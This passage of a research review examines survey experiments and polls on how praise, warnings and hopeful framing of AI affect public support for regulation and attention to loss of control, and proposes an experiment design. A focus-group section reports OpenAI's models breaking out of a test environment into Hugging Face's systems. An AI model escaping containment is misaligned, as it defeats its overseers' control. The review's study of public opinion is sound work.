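Nearly all of the drop in willingness to sign a petition after the balanced statement came from the optimistic petition, which lost 3.4 points. The total share willing to sign one of the other two, both of which called for protecting workers, hardly changed. The drop is therefore weak evidence that balance calms people into doing nothing, since the balanced statement mainly reduced enthusiasm for campaigning on AI's behalf. Only about 3 percent of the sample actually signed on the website, and the researchers couldn't match those signatures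 to the statements people had read.

The statements mostly weakened participants' earlier opinions. The pessimistic and balanced ones raised worries about jobs chiefly among people who had started out optimistic. Contrary to what cultural cognition would suggest, the researchers found no significant differences by political ideology. AI and jobs may not yet divide parties the way nuclear power or guns do. If so, the pattern could change once politicians take sides.

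About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again, found no remaining differences in demand for intervention, and concluded that the effects didn't last. That is likely true for the pessimistic statement. But with roughly 750 people per group, the follow-up would have missed a lasting four-point effect more often than not, so it provides little evidence about whether the balanced statement's effect persisted.

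### Praise, warnings and rules

Most experiments have used one-sided messages. They are still relevant to balanced optimism, because good news is most likely to reduce support for regulation when presented alone. If a page of benefits doesn't reduce that support, a hopeful sentence after a list of dangers might not either.

In a May 2024 survey experiment with about 3,000 Americans, some participants read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Others read an article on the harm it might do in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition. On a seven-point scale, people who had read about risks rated federal regulation of AI 0.21 points more important than the control group did. They also agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points on the same kind of scale, that scientists should understand all the problems that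 might arise before releasing more AI applications, a view close to support for slower development.

The article on benefits raised people's expectations of AI by 0.40 points but did not clearly lower the importance they gave to regulation or their agreement with caution. People could evidently become more hopeful about AI and still want about as much regulation.

These results may be biased because the researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while the control group had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who had read about benefits and 877 who had read about risks. If the groups started at the same size, the researchers dropped more than a third of the readers. Those who remained may have already cared more about regulation, which would exaggerate the effect of the risk article and could hide a fall in support after the benefit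 article.

The other reason is that the published text probably contains a copying error. It gives the same figures for two different outcomes, whether people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks and whether they support developing it. Both reportedly rose by 0.24 after the benefit article and fell by 0.67 after the risk article, with identical p-values. The figures for support for regulation are separate.

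A year later, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) seemed to find that praise for AI had a different effect. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, they gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a paragraph on AI and the environment. Some participants read a favourable paragraph, which said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, or by 40 percent in combination with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read an unfavourable one, which said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. The researchers attributed each paragraph to scientists for half its readers and to a news article for the other half.

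Brodeur and colleagues' evidence that favourable messages lowered support for regulation is weaker than their abstract implies. On a scale from −100 to 100, readers of the favourable paragraph were 4.2 points less supportive of stricter environmental rules for AI companies than the control group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9.8 to 1.4. The result narrowly failed the one-sided test they had committed to in advance, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction and is easier to pass than a two-sided test.

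The version attributed to a news article produced a fall of 6.0 points, which was significant on that one-sided test but not on the usual two-sided test for a change in either direction. When the researchers followed their original rule for excluding inattentive participants, the fall was 6.8 points and just significant on both tests. But researchers who analyze a result in several ways will often find one that makes it significant.

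The unfavourable paragraph raised support for stricter rules by 5.4 points, which was statistically significant in a one-sided test but narrowly missed significance in the usual two-sided test. The clearest result is the gap of almost 10 points between readers of the favourable and unfavourable paragraphs, which is hard to explain by chance. Messages about AI's environmental effects therefore seem to influence support for regulation, though it is less clear how much of the gap came from praise and how much from warnings.

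Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of people's answers puts the three studies on a common scale. The standard deviations can be estimated from the published margins of error. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations means a random reader would be more supportive than a random non-reader about 53 times in 100.

| Subject of the message | Outcome | Praise | Mixed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
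| AI in everyday life, 2024 | Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | Not tested | +0.12 |
| AI and jobs, 2024 | Whether politicians should intervene | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| AI and the environment, 2025 | Stricter environmental rules | −0.09 (may be chance) | Not tested | +0.11 |

Warnings had similar effects in all three studies, even though the subjects and questions were very different. Praise had smaller and less certain effects. The apparent disagreement between the first and third studies may not be real. An effect as large as the one Brodeur and colleagues estimated would be a fall of about 0.16 points on the 2024 survey's seven-point scale, which a survey of that size would fail to detect about half the time.

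If the difference is real, the most likely reason is how directly the message addresses the reason for the rule. Someone who learns that AI saves energy has less reason to support environmental rules on AI companies, while reading that AI will personalise lessons and improve diagnosis teaches them nothing about whether it is dangerous. Balanced optimism makes a claim about the dangers themselves, so "The risks can be managed" might reduce support for rules more than a page of unrelated benefits does. That weakens the argument that a hopeful sentence can't reduce support where pure praise has failed to.

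Support for regulation was already high, so it had more room to fall than to rise. In a 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A lack of room to fall therefore can't explain why praising AI had so little effect on support for regulation.

Praise had a much clearer effect on support for promoting AI. The favourable environmental paragraph raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling systems by 15 points, more than three times its estimated effect on regulation. Readers of the optimistic politician's message were 3.3 points more likely to choose tax credits for innovation. Good news about AI may increase support for public spending on it more than it increases opposition to regulation. Such spending can conflict with regulation in practice, since a government that has invested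 in an industry may be slower to restrain it, but a survey question about regulation doesn't measure that effect.

Using AI can also make people like it more without making them want less from government. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), some of the 1,041 British adults in the study were asked to try generative AI. They became more positive about it and more supportive of progressive social policy. This result concerns social policy rather than AI oversight, but it is another reason not to treat how much people like the technology as a guide to what they want from government.

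### When risks change what benefits are worth

In all these studies, researchers compared average opinions. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a German team (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) instead studied how people combine risks and benefits into a judgment. They gave about 1,150 adults a short newspaper article on collaborative robots, which share tasks and workspace with factory staff. Each article was either favourable or unfavourable and focused on safety, job security or workers' autonomy.

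The articles had modest effects on average. On percentage scales, people rated the robots' benefits at 64.8 after a favourable article and 62.8 after an unfavourable one, and the robots' overall value at 60.0 and 56.8, respectively. The paper reports that perceived risk was higher after unfavourable articles, but its printed averages show the opposite. Higher scores on that scale may indicate greater safety rather than greater risk.

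After a favourable article, perceived benefits added to the value people placed on the robots and perceived risks subtracted from it, independently of each other. After an unfavourable article, the riskier people thought the robots were, the less the benefits affected how much they valued them.

If that holds for AI, it is a problem for the weighted-sum model, in which a large enough benefit can offset any danger. It also suggests that when a hopeful ending follows a frightening passage, promising cures might achieve little, because readers who feel at risk discount benefits. Persuading readers that the danger is controllable might achieve more, because they would also stop discounting the cures.

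This is speculative because the articles were one-sided, there was no control group, and Brauner and colleagues did not ask about regulation. They also measured perceived risk and benefit after people had read the articles, so the way these ratings combine is correlational and could be explained by something else about the participants.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers compared an even-handed message about AI with the same message plus a hopeful conclusion. No other experiment from 2025 or 2026 is known to include this comparison, though an unpublished or obscure one may exist.

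Some experiments come close to testing balanced-optimism framing. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, conducted between July 2022 and March 2023. They included a control group that read nothing, and they measured a relevant outcome, support for policies to prevent AI from causing harm. But every message was about bias in AI systems, and the researchers compared ways of explaining that problem, not ways of ending an account of AI's promise and danger.

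The missing experiment would be fairly simple. All participants except those in two comparison groups would read the same few sentences on AI's benefits and dangers, including loss of control. They would then read one of four endings.

| Group | Verdict | Remedy | What people read last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | No | No | "People will be discussing these questions for years." |
| Verdict alone | Yes | No | "These dangers can be managed, and the benefits are within reach." |
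| Remedy alone | No | Yes | "One proposal is that governments require safety tests before release." |
| Verdict and remedy | Yes | Yes | "These dangers can be managed if governments require safety tests before release." |
| Warning only | No | No | The dangers, without the benefits |
| Unrelated text | No | No | A passage of similar length on another subject |

The first four groups separate the optimistic verdict from the remedy, which writers usually combine. Comparing "verdict alone" with "even-handed" would show the effect of the verdict without a remedy. Comparing "verdict and remedy" with "remedy alone" would show what the verdict adds when people have also read about a remedy. If balanced optimism calms people, the group that read the verdict should support oversight less in both comparisons. If it works mainly by telling people about a remedy, support should rise in both groups that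 read about safety tests, with or without the verdict.

The even-handed group needs a closing sentence too. Without one, its message would end on a benefit or a danger, and readers might best remember whichever came last. Researchers should also randomise the order of the benefits and dangers, and write several versions of every text so that the result doesn't depend on one particular wording.

The warning is included to check that the experiment can detect an effect. If even a plain warning has no measurable effect, then finding none from a hopeful sentence is only weak evidence that the sentence doesn't matter. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a "Doomsday" packet of articles on severe risks from AI for the same reason, alongside packets that test wording.

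All participants, including those who read the unrelated text, should have to stay on the page for a minimum time. FrameWorks Institute kept readers on each message for at least 30 seconds. Setting a minimum time is better than excluding fast readers afterwards, which left the 2024 survey with uneven groups.

#### What to ask

Support for oversight should be the main outcome. Reusing Lundgren and Tallberg's 1-to-7 question on whether AI requires regulation would make the results comparable with theirs. The researchers should also ask about specific policies: safety tests, outside audits, liability for harm and a pause in developing the most powerful systems. The messages mention only the tests. If the hopeful ending raised support for tests but lowered it for a pause, a single question about regulation would not reveal the difference.

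Measuring concern requires separate questions about how likely and how serious each danger is. Lundgren and Tallberg's question about risk isn't suitable because its scale runs from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Like the question of whether benefits outweigh risks, it can't distinguish people who see a great deal of both from people who see neither.

Attention is the hardest to measure, because any question about AI reminds people of it. To avoid this, researchers could contact participants again a week later, in a survey that appears to be about something else, and ask them to name the most important problems facing their country. The first survey could also end with a chance to write to a legislator, since the petition results show that people's opinions and their willingness to act don't always change together.

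The researchers should ask readers how honest and knowledgeable the author seemed. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) cites earlier findings that people see communicators who admit risks as more honest than those who mention only benefits. If the same happens here, it would help to know whether that trust makes readers believe the warning or the reassurance.

#### How many people

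The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 percent threshold, researchers need about 15.7/*d*² people in each:

| Difference to detect | People per group | Total for six groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 | 2,300 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 9,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 37,700 |

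Brodeur and colleagues planned for a difference of 0.20, which is common in such studies but was larger than any effect they found on support for regulation. A whole article of warnings changed that support by only about 0.12, and one extra sentence will probably change it less. So 0.10 is the largest difference it is sensible to plan for.

With 1,750 people per group, or 10,500 in all, the experiment would be slightly smaller than the one by Battiston and colleagues. It would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.10. If the hopeful ending had no effect, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of ruling out a difference that large in either direction, so a null result would be more informative than it was in the 2020 survey.

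Asking people about regulation a week before they read any message would let researchers detect smaller differences with the same sample, because they could adjust for each person's initial view. If the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.7, the same 10,500 people could reveal a difference of about 0.07. The week's gap matters because people who answer the same question twice in ten minutes may repeat their first answer.

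Testing whether the verdict has a different effect with a remedy than without one takes more people, because it means comparing two differences. Detecting a gap of 0.10 between them would require about 3,100 people in each of the four main groups. Researchers who couldn't recruit that many people could still estimate each difference separately, but finding that one was significant and the other wasn't wouldn't prove that the remedy mattered.

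The follow-up would be the first part of the study to exceed the budget. The follow-up by Battiston and colleagues included about a quarter of their original sample. At that rate, each group would shrink to about 460 people, and the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.18. Testing whether a hopeful ending still influenced people after a week would require paying most of them to come back.

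## Experiments on AI messages and attention to loss of control

People can want strict rules for AI without thinking about losing control of it. Most experiments on support for regulation used messages about jobs, energy or AI in general, so they can't show whether a hopeful message would make people think less about loss of control. Researchers who mentioned catastrophe found that people readily judge it more likely after reading or hearing about it, without becoming clearly less worried about other dangers. It is much less certain that people also pay more attention to it. None of these researchers reports following up with participants to see whether effects lasted.

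### Doom and present harms

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI as a catastrophe for humanity, present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

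Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings compared with no headlines.

| What people rated | Scale | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
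| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (may be chance) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | +0.36 (may be chance) | +0.07 (may be chance) |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (may be chance) |

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the impact people expected from present harms, which narrowly missed significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The June experiment makes a fall that large unlikely, since its estimate was +0.11, with a 95% interval of about −0.18 to 0.40 (calculated from the p-value). Even people who had just read about catastrophe thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense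 of alertness to present problems.

But ratings are a poor way to measure distraction, which is a matter of attention. Someone can rate every danger nine out of ten, while a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has limited time, so attention may well be scarce even when concern is plentiful. The first two experiments also included rankings and a petition, but the published article concentrates on the ratings.

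Other evidence suggests that concern is plentiful. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that 403 Americans rated 16 worries about AI in October 2025, including superintelligence and handing major decisions to AI systems. Every pair of worries was positively correlated, averaging 0.48. People who worried about one thing tended to worry about the rest, though some of this may only reflect a habit of choosing high or low numbers.

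The result on distraction is of limited use for judging balanced optimism, because the published estimates cover only the effect of catastrophe headlines on concern about present harms. An essay like Gates's from 2026, which was about jobs, criminals and children, raises the reverse question of whether discussing present harms draws attention away from loss of control. The article also gives no estimate for the effect of the headlines about benefits. And a hopeful conclusion might calm readers without distracting them, if they keep thinking about loss of control but believe that someone will prevent it.

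Judging by the experiments, including loss of control in an article on AI's dangers probably won't make readers care less about jobs or bias, which weakens one excuse for leaving it out.

### Ending on hope

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment, done for a master's dissertation at Oxford, that came closer to testing a hopeful ending. The 1,200 American participants either were in a control group or read one of three articles on existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. All three said that powerful systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

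The fearful article raised perceived existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9 percent gave the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Yet all three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, whose readers were more inclined to think regulation would work.

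This is the pattern to expect if hope calms people without making them want fewer rules, and it fits the research on fear appeals. For a six-month pause in AI development, however, the fearful article raised support the most, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to support the pause. A hopeful ending might therefore reduce support for a pause without reducing support for an agency.

Johanna also measured something close to attention: whether people intended to read more about AI's risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. These intentions rose slightly after the fearful article and after the hopeful one, but Johanna reports no such rise after the mixed article, the one most like balanced optimism. Stronger fear and stronger hope both went with stronger intentions, and perhaps a text that frightens and then reassures leaves people with less of each.

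The experiment had about 300 people per group, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.23 standard deviations, so the mixed article could have slightly raised or lowered support for regulation compared with the fearful one. The experiment also used only one article of each kind. The hopeful content was about reducing risk, not cures or prosperity, and no group read an even-handed text. Johanna also urges caution, having tested many things without firm hypotheses.

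### Higher odds and higher priority

A person can come to think a catastrophe more likely without ranking it higher among the world's problems. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll in which 27 percent of American voters called human extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their top two issues. Since 25 percent of voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2 percent called it likely and included AI. That is roughly 7 percent of those who called extinction likely, close to the 6 percent among all voters.

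The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make existential risks better known, surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people for its 2023 study *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. Participants answered questions before and after they read an article or watched a video about AI as a threat to humanity. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and their attention to the risk also rose.

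The study also asked people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction, without suggesting any, before and just after they saw a warning about AI. After the warning, an average of 40 percent mentioned AI for the first time or placed it higher than before. An open question like this is a good way to measure what comes to mind, but almost any topic would come to mind more easily just after a warning about it. The study had no control group, and Existential Risk Observatory did not investigate how long the change lasted. The list was also limited to causes of extinction, so it can't show whether AI rose above concerns such as housing or health care.

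In a more recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who heard about an hour of arguments at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

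| Answers from 89 people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of existential risk | 50% | 70% |
| Average estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Agreed strongly | 73% | 85% |

The rise in the median exaggerates how much people changed their minds. They chose from seven ranges, and the median rose by one range, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. People who had known little about the subject moved most, by an average of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts moved up and two moved down. These numbers are too small to show that experts found the counterarguments more convincing.

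The audience had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title, and only about half of the roughly 180 people there completed both surveys. The study had no comparison group, and people gave their second answers in the room where the speaker, who was one of the researchers, had just made his case.

Nearly everyone already agreed on the priority question before the event, so agreement had little room to rise. It went from 93 to 96 percent, a difference of about two people. Strong agreement rose more, by about eleven people, so the event may have made supporters more committed. But it is easy to agree that something should be a priority, and participants didn't have to rank AI against other problems.

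The probability question included an instruction to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded by outside intervention. Someone could answer 70 percent and still believe that governments can manage the danger if they intervene. A high estimate therefore doesn't show that a person has rejected the hopeful conclusion of balanced optimism.

### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs scored highest on average and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last.

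The scores measure preference between messages. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked for the strongest and weakest. A person saw any given message about three times. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Nobody had to do either, and there was no group that saw no messages.

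This method is good at separating messages that people would all rate highly on an ordinary scale, but it can't show whether any of them works. A message could come last of 18 and still make people more likely to act than no message would, so Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they conclude that existential risk fails to mobilise concern or action. Their abstract also says the existential risk message did worst across all demographics, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 in their fuller results.

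Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could sharply lower a theme's average. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist pulled down an average that would otherwise have been about zero. Jobs, the highest-scoring theme, may be less useful than its score suggests. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

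The researchers openly want to mobilise the public. They hope that anger over everyday harms will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe, but admit that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. Their aim may help explain why they treat a relative score as settling which strategy to use, though it doesn't invalidate the ranking.

They also looked at Google searches, which measure attention more directly than a survey can. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after AI leaders signed a public warning in May 2023. They rose a little in August 2025, as did searches for "AI regulation", when news of a 16-year-old's suicide led to far more searches about AI and suicide. A present harm may therefore have drawn some attention to a distant one rather than away from it. The evidence is weak because search figures are volatile and very few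 people searched for "AI extinction".

### An incident people could picture

Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third in that test, well ahead of those about existential risk, although both themes involve mass death. A danger people can't picture may put them off more than catastrophe does.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 participants in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, but those about an individual victim raised it more than those with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one set in the future. So a danger can seem vivid before it has happened, though it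 helps to describe someone it happens to.

Loss of control is hard to describe that way, but by the summer of 2026 campaigners had a real incident to use. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August to develop a case for safety rules. In a dial test, people register their reactions as they listen to a script. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

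For the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's models breaking out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

The groups were small, the second round used different sessions, and the script had changed in other ways, so the incident may not be the only reason for the improvement. Still, the contrast is relevant to balanced-optimism messages, many of which rely on the authority of people like Altman and Amodei. If an executive's warning doesn't convince conservatives, his reassurance may not either. A separate techno-optimistic script also did badly, because people doubted its promises about health, food and the economy. It argued against the safety script and did not combine the two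 positions, so the test doesn't show how people would react to a speaker who described the incident and then said that companies could prevent another.

Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Their support did not depend on getting them to think about loss of control, though doing so might affect which rules they fought for.

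### Four readings for experts

People who already know about AI may be harder to persuade. Field randomly assigned each expert in his survey one of four readings and asked for their views before and after. In one, Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, explained the fear that AI would not share human aims. Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* warned mostly about other technologies. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* described a dramatic scenario for the near future. The fourth, meant as a baseline, was a WIRED article on a technique for blocking malicious use of AI, which did not mention superhuman systems or extinction.

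Experts found Russell's text the most convincing. Some objected to arguments that extended a trend line into the future, probably referring to Aschenbrenner. But the readings did not clearly differ in their effect on the experts' beliefs. Overall, the experts became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Comparing groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, or around one point on the survey's five-point scale. The headline experiments with the general public found much smaller effects. The result therefore can't show that arguments don't change experts' views, or that an article about a technical fix draws as much attention to alignment as a warning does.

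The experts who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Those who saw advanced AI as an agent that might try to preserve itself were more worried. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. That gap doesn't show that learning about the field changes people's minds.

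### AI as a pattern-finder

If seeing AI as a tool makes loss of control seem far-fetched, a definition of AI that sounds accurate could reduce attention to that risk even if it offers no reassurance. FrameWorks Institute tested such definitions in a project with 8,255 participants, but the finding about sentience came from a pilot survey of 250 people, who described AI in their own words and then each read one of five definitions.

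Two definitions worked best. One was that AI is "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts ...". The other was that AI can find such patterns "but does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". Both helped people understand that AI finds patterns and made them focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. But only 21 percent of participants said their understanding of AI had changed, and the researchers asked only those people to describe how. Everyone in the pilot read a definition, so there was no untreated group.

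The FrameWorks Institute did not ask about loss of control. That danger doesn't require consciousness, since a system could pursue a goal its developers never intended without feeling anything. People who understand this could accept either definition and still worry, but those whose idea of the danger comes from films about machines that become conscious might conclude there is nothing left to fear.

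The later survey experiments raise the same difficulty. Messages about the people who design, test and monitor AI reduced agreement that AI can function without humans by about 4 to 6 percent compared with no message. The researchers treated that belief as a misconception, which was reasonable when they ran the experiments in 2022 and 2023. By 2026, AI agents could work for long stretches without help, so a reader who had learned that humans are involved at every stage might underestimate what these agents can do alone.

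The wording suited a project about bias, which comes from human data and human choices. The FrameWorks Institute also wanted to move public discussion away from "inevitable harms", and people who think harm is inevitable have little reason to demand rules. A definition could serve both purposes by adding that AI systems, though not conscious, can pursue goals in ways their developers did not intend. Testing this definition against the shorter one would show whether telling people that AI is not sentient also makes them forget about the risk of losing control of it.

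## Polls on AI concern and oversight up to late 2026

By late 2026, more Americans expected harm from AI than expected good, though many expected both. Large majorities wanted stricter oversight. In September, AI researchers and executives warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. In the following weeks, more people called AI a priority for the government, but the share who thought it harmful overall barely changed.

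Poll respondents had seen praise of AI, warnings about it, and every mixture of the two. Pollsters don't record what each person has read, so they can't link answers to even-handed messages or to balanced optimism. But most Americans still worry about AI and want rules for it, which limits how much hopeful messages can have calmed the public.

### Harm and good together

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of Americans think AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 39 percent think it does more harm and 9 percent think it does more good. The "more harm" share had fallen from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025 before rising again in 2026. Among people aged 18 to 29, however, it is well above its 2023 level, at 47 percent compared with 30 percent. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also describes rising concern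 in that group.

Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned, 37 percent equally both and 9 percent more excited. The concerned share rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT spread and news coverage of AI multiplied. Most of that increase came from the "equally" group, which shrank by 10 points. The figures have hardly changed since then.

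Separate questions can show how much benefit and how much harm a person sees in AI, which an "equal" answer can't. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March 2026 that 80 percent of adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI and 35 percent were at least somewhat excited, so at least 15 percent were both. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones, which gives a higher minimum overlap of 21 percent.

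A respondent who calls AI's overall effect "equal" might also hold firm views that point in opposite directions, such as that AI will help medical research but hurt jobs. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the impact people expect AI to have over ten years in 13 areas. For medical research, 57 percent expected a positive impact and 16 percent a negative one. For jobs, the figures were 12 and 58 percent, and for privacy, 6 and 69 percent.

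People also express mixed feelings about AI when pollsters don't offer them as an answer. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 adults said aloud how they felt about AI, and the largest group, 33 percent, fell into a category the firm called "concerned but mixed".

Much of the public thus already believes something like an even-handed message, that AI brings both benefits and risks. Far fewer seem to accept what balanced optimism adds, that the risks can be managed. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Fox News poll from January 2026 in which only 36 percent of voters were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI, down from 39 percent in 2023. Voters who lack that confidence may still think that someone else could manage the dangers, but they will be harder to persuade that governments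 can.

### The question as a frame

A poll question is itself a frame, and the answers it allows may matter more than its wording. Gallup asks about AI's effect on society and offers a middle answer. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do "more good than harm" or "more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives and offers no middle answer. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 34 percent expected more good, 55 percent expected more harm, and 11 percent had no opinion.

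If both samples held the same views and understood the questions in the same way, removing Gallup's middle answer would have moved 25 of its 52 percentage points to "more good", 16 to "more harm" and 11 to no opinion. The public would look both more hopeful and more alarmed, although nobody had changed their mind. The assumption is rough, because one question was about daily life and the other about society, but it shows why the difference between a two-way result and a three-way one shouldn't be read as a trend.

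People give more favourable answers about AI when the question is friendlier. In Echelon Insights' *April 2026 Consumer Omnibus Topline* (2026), 53 percent of respondents had a favourable "overall impression" of AI and 40 percent had an unfavourable one. This was within weeks of the Quinnipiac poll in which most people expected more harm than good. Around the same time, YouGov (2026) asked people to choose all the descriptions that fitted their feelings about advances in AI, and 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical". Someone who uses a chatbot daily and fears for their job could honestly give all of these answers.

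Poll results vary most on extinction. The table compares four questions, with figures from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Jain, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
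| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate, including 37% significant or almost certain |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned people are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

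These results more plausibly reflect differences in the questions than a fear of extinction that halved in eight months and then nearly tripled by the autumn. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could reasonably be very concerned about it, call the risk moderate and say that it isn't likely. The gap between the first two polls is harder to explain, since both asked about likelihood. One surveyed adults and the other registered voters, but that probably explains little of the gap, so the phrasing may explain most of it.

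Some polls frame the issue more strongly by making respondents choose between safety and progress. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported in December 2025 that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, respondents chose safe and responsible development rather than keeping a lead over other countries by 73 to 23 percent (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). Quinnipiac respondents chose safety over staying at the forefront of innovation by 81 to 14 percent (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026).

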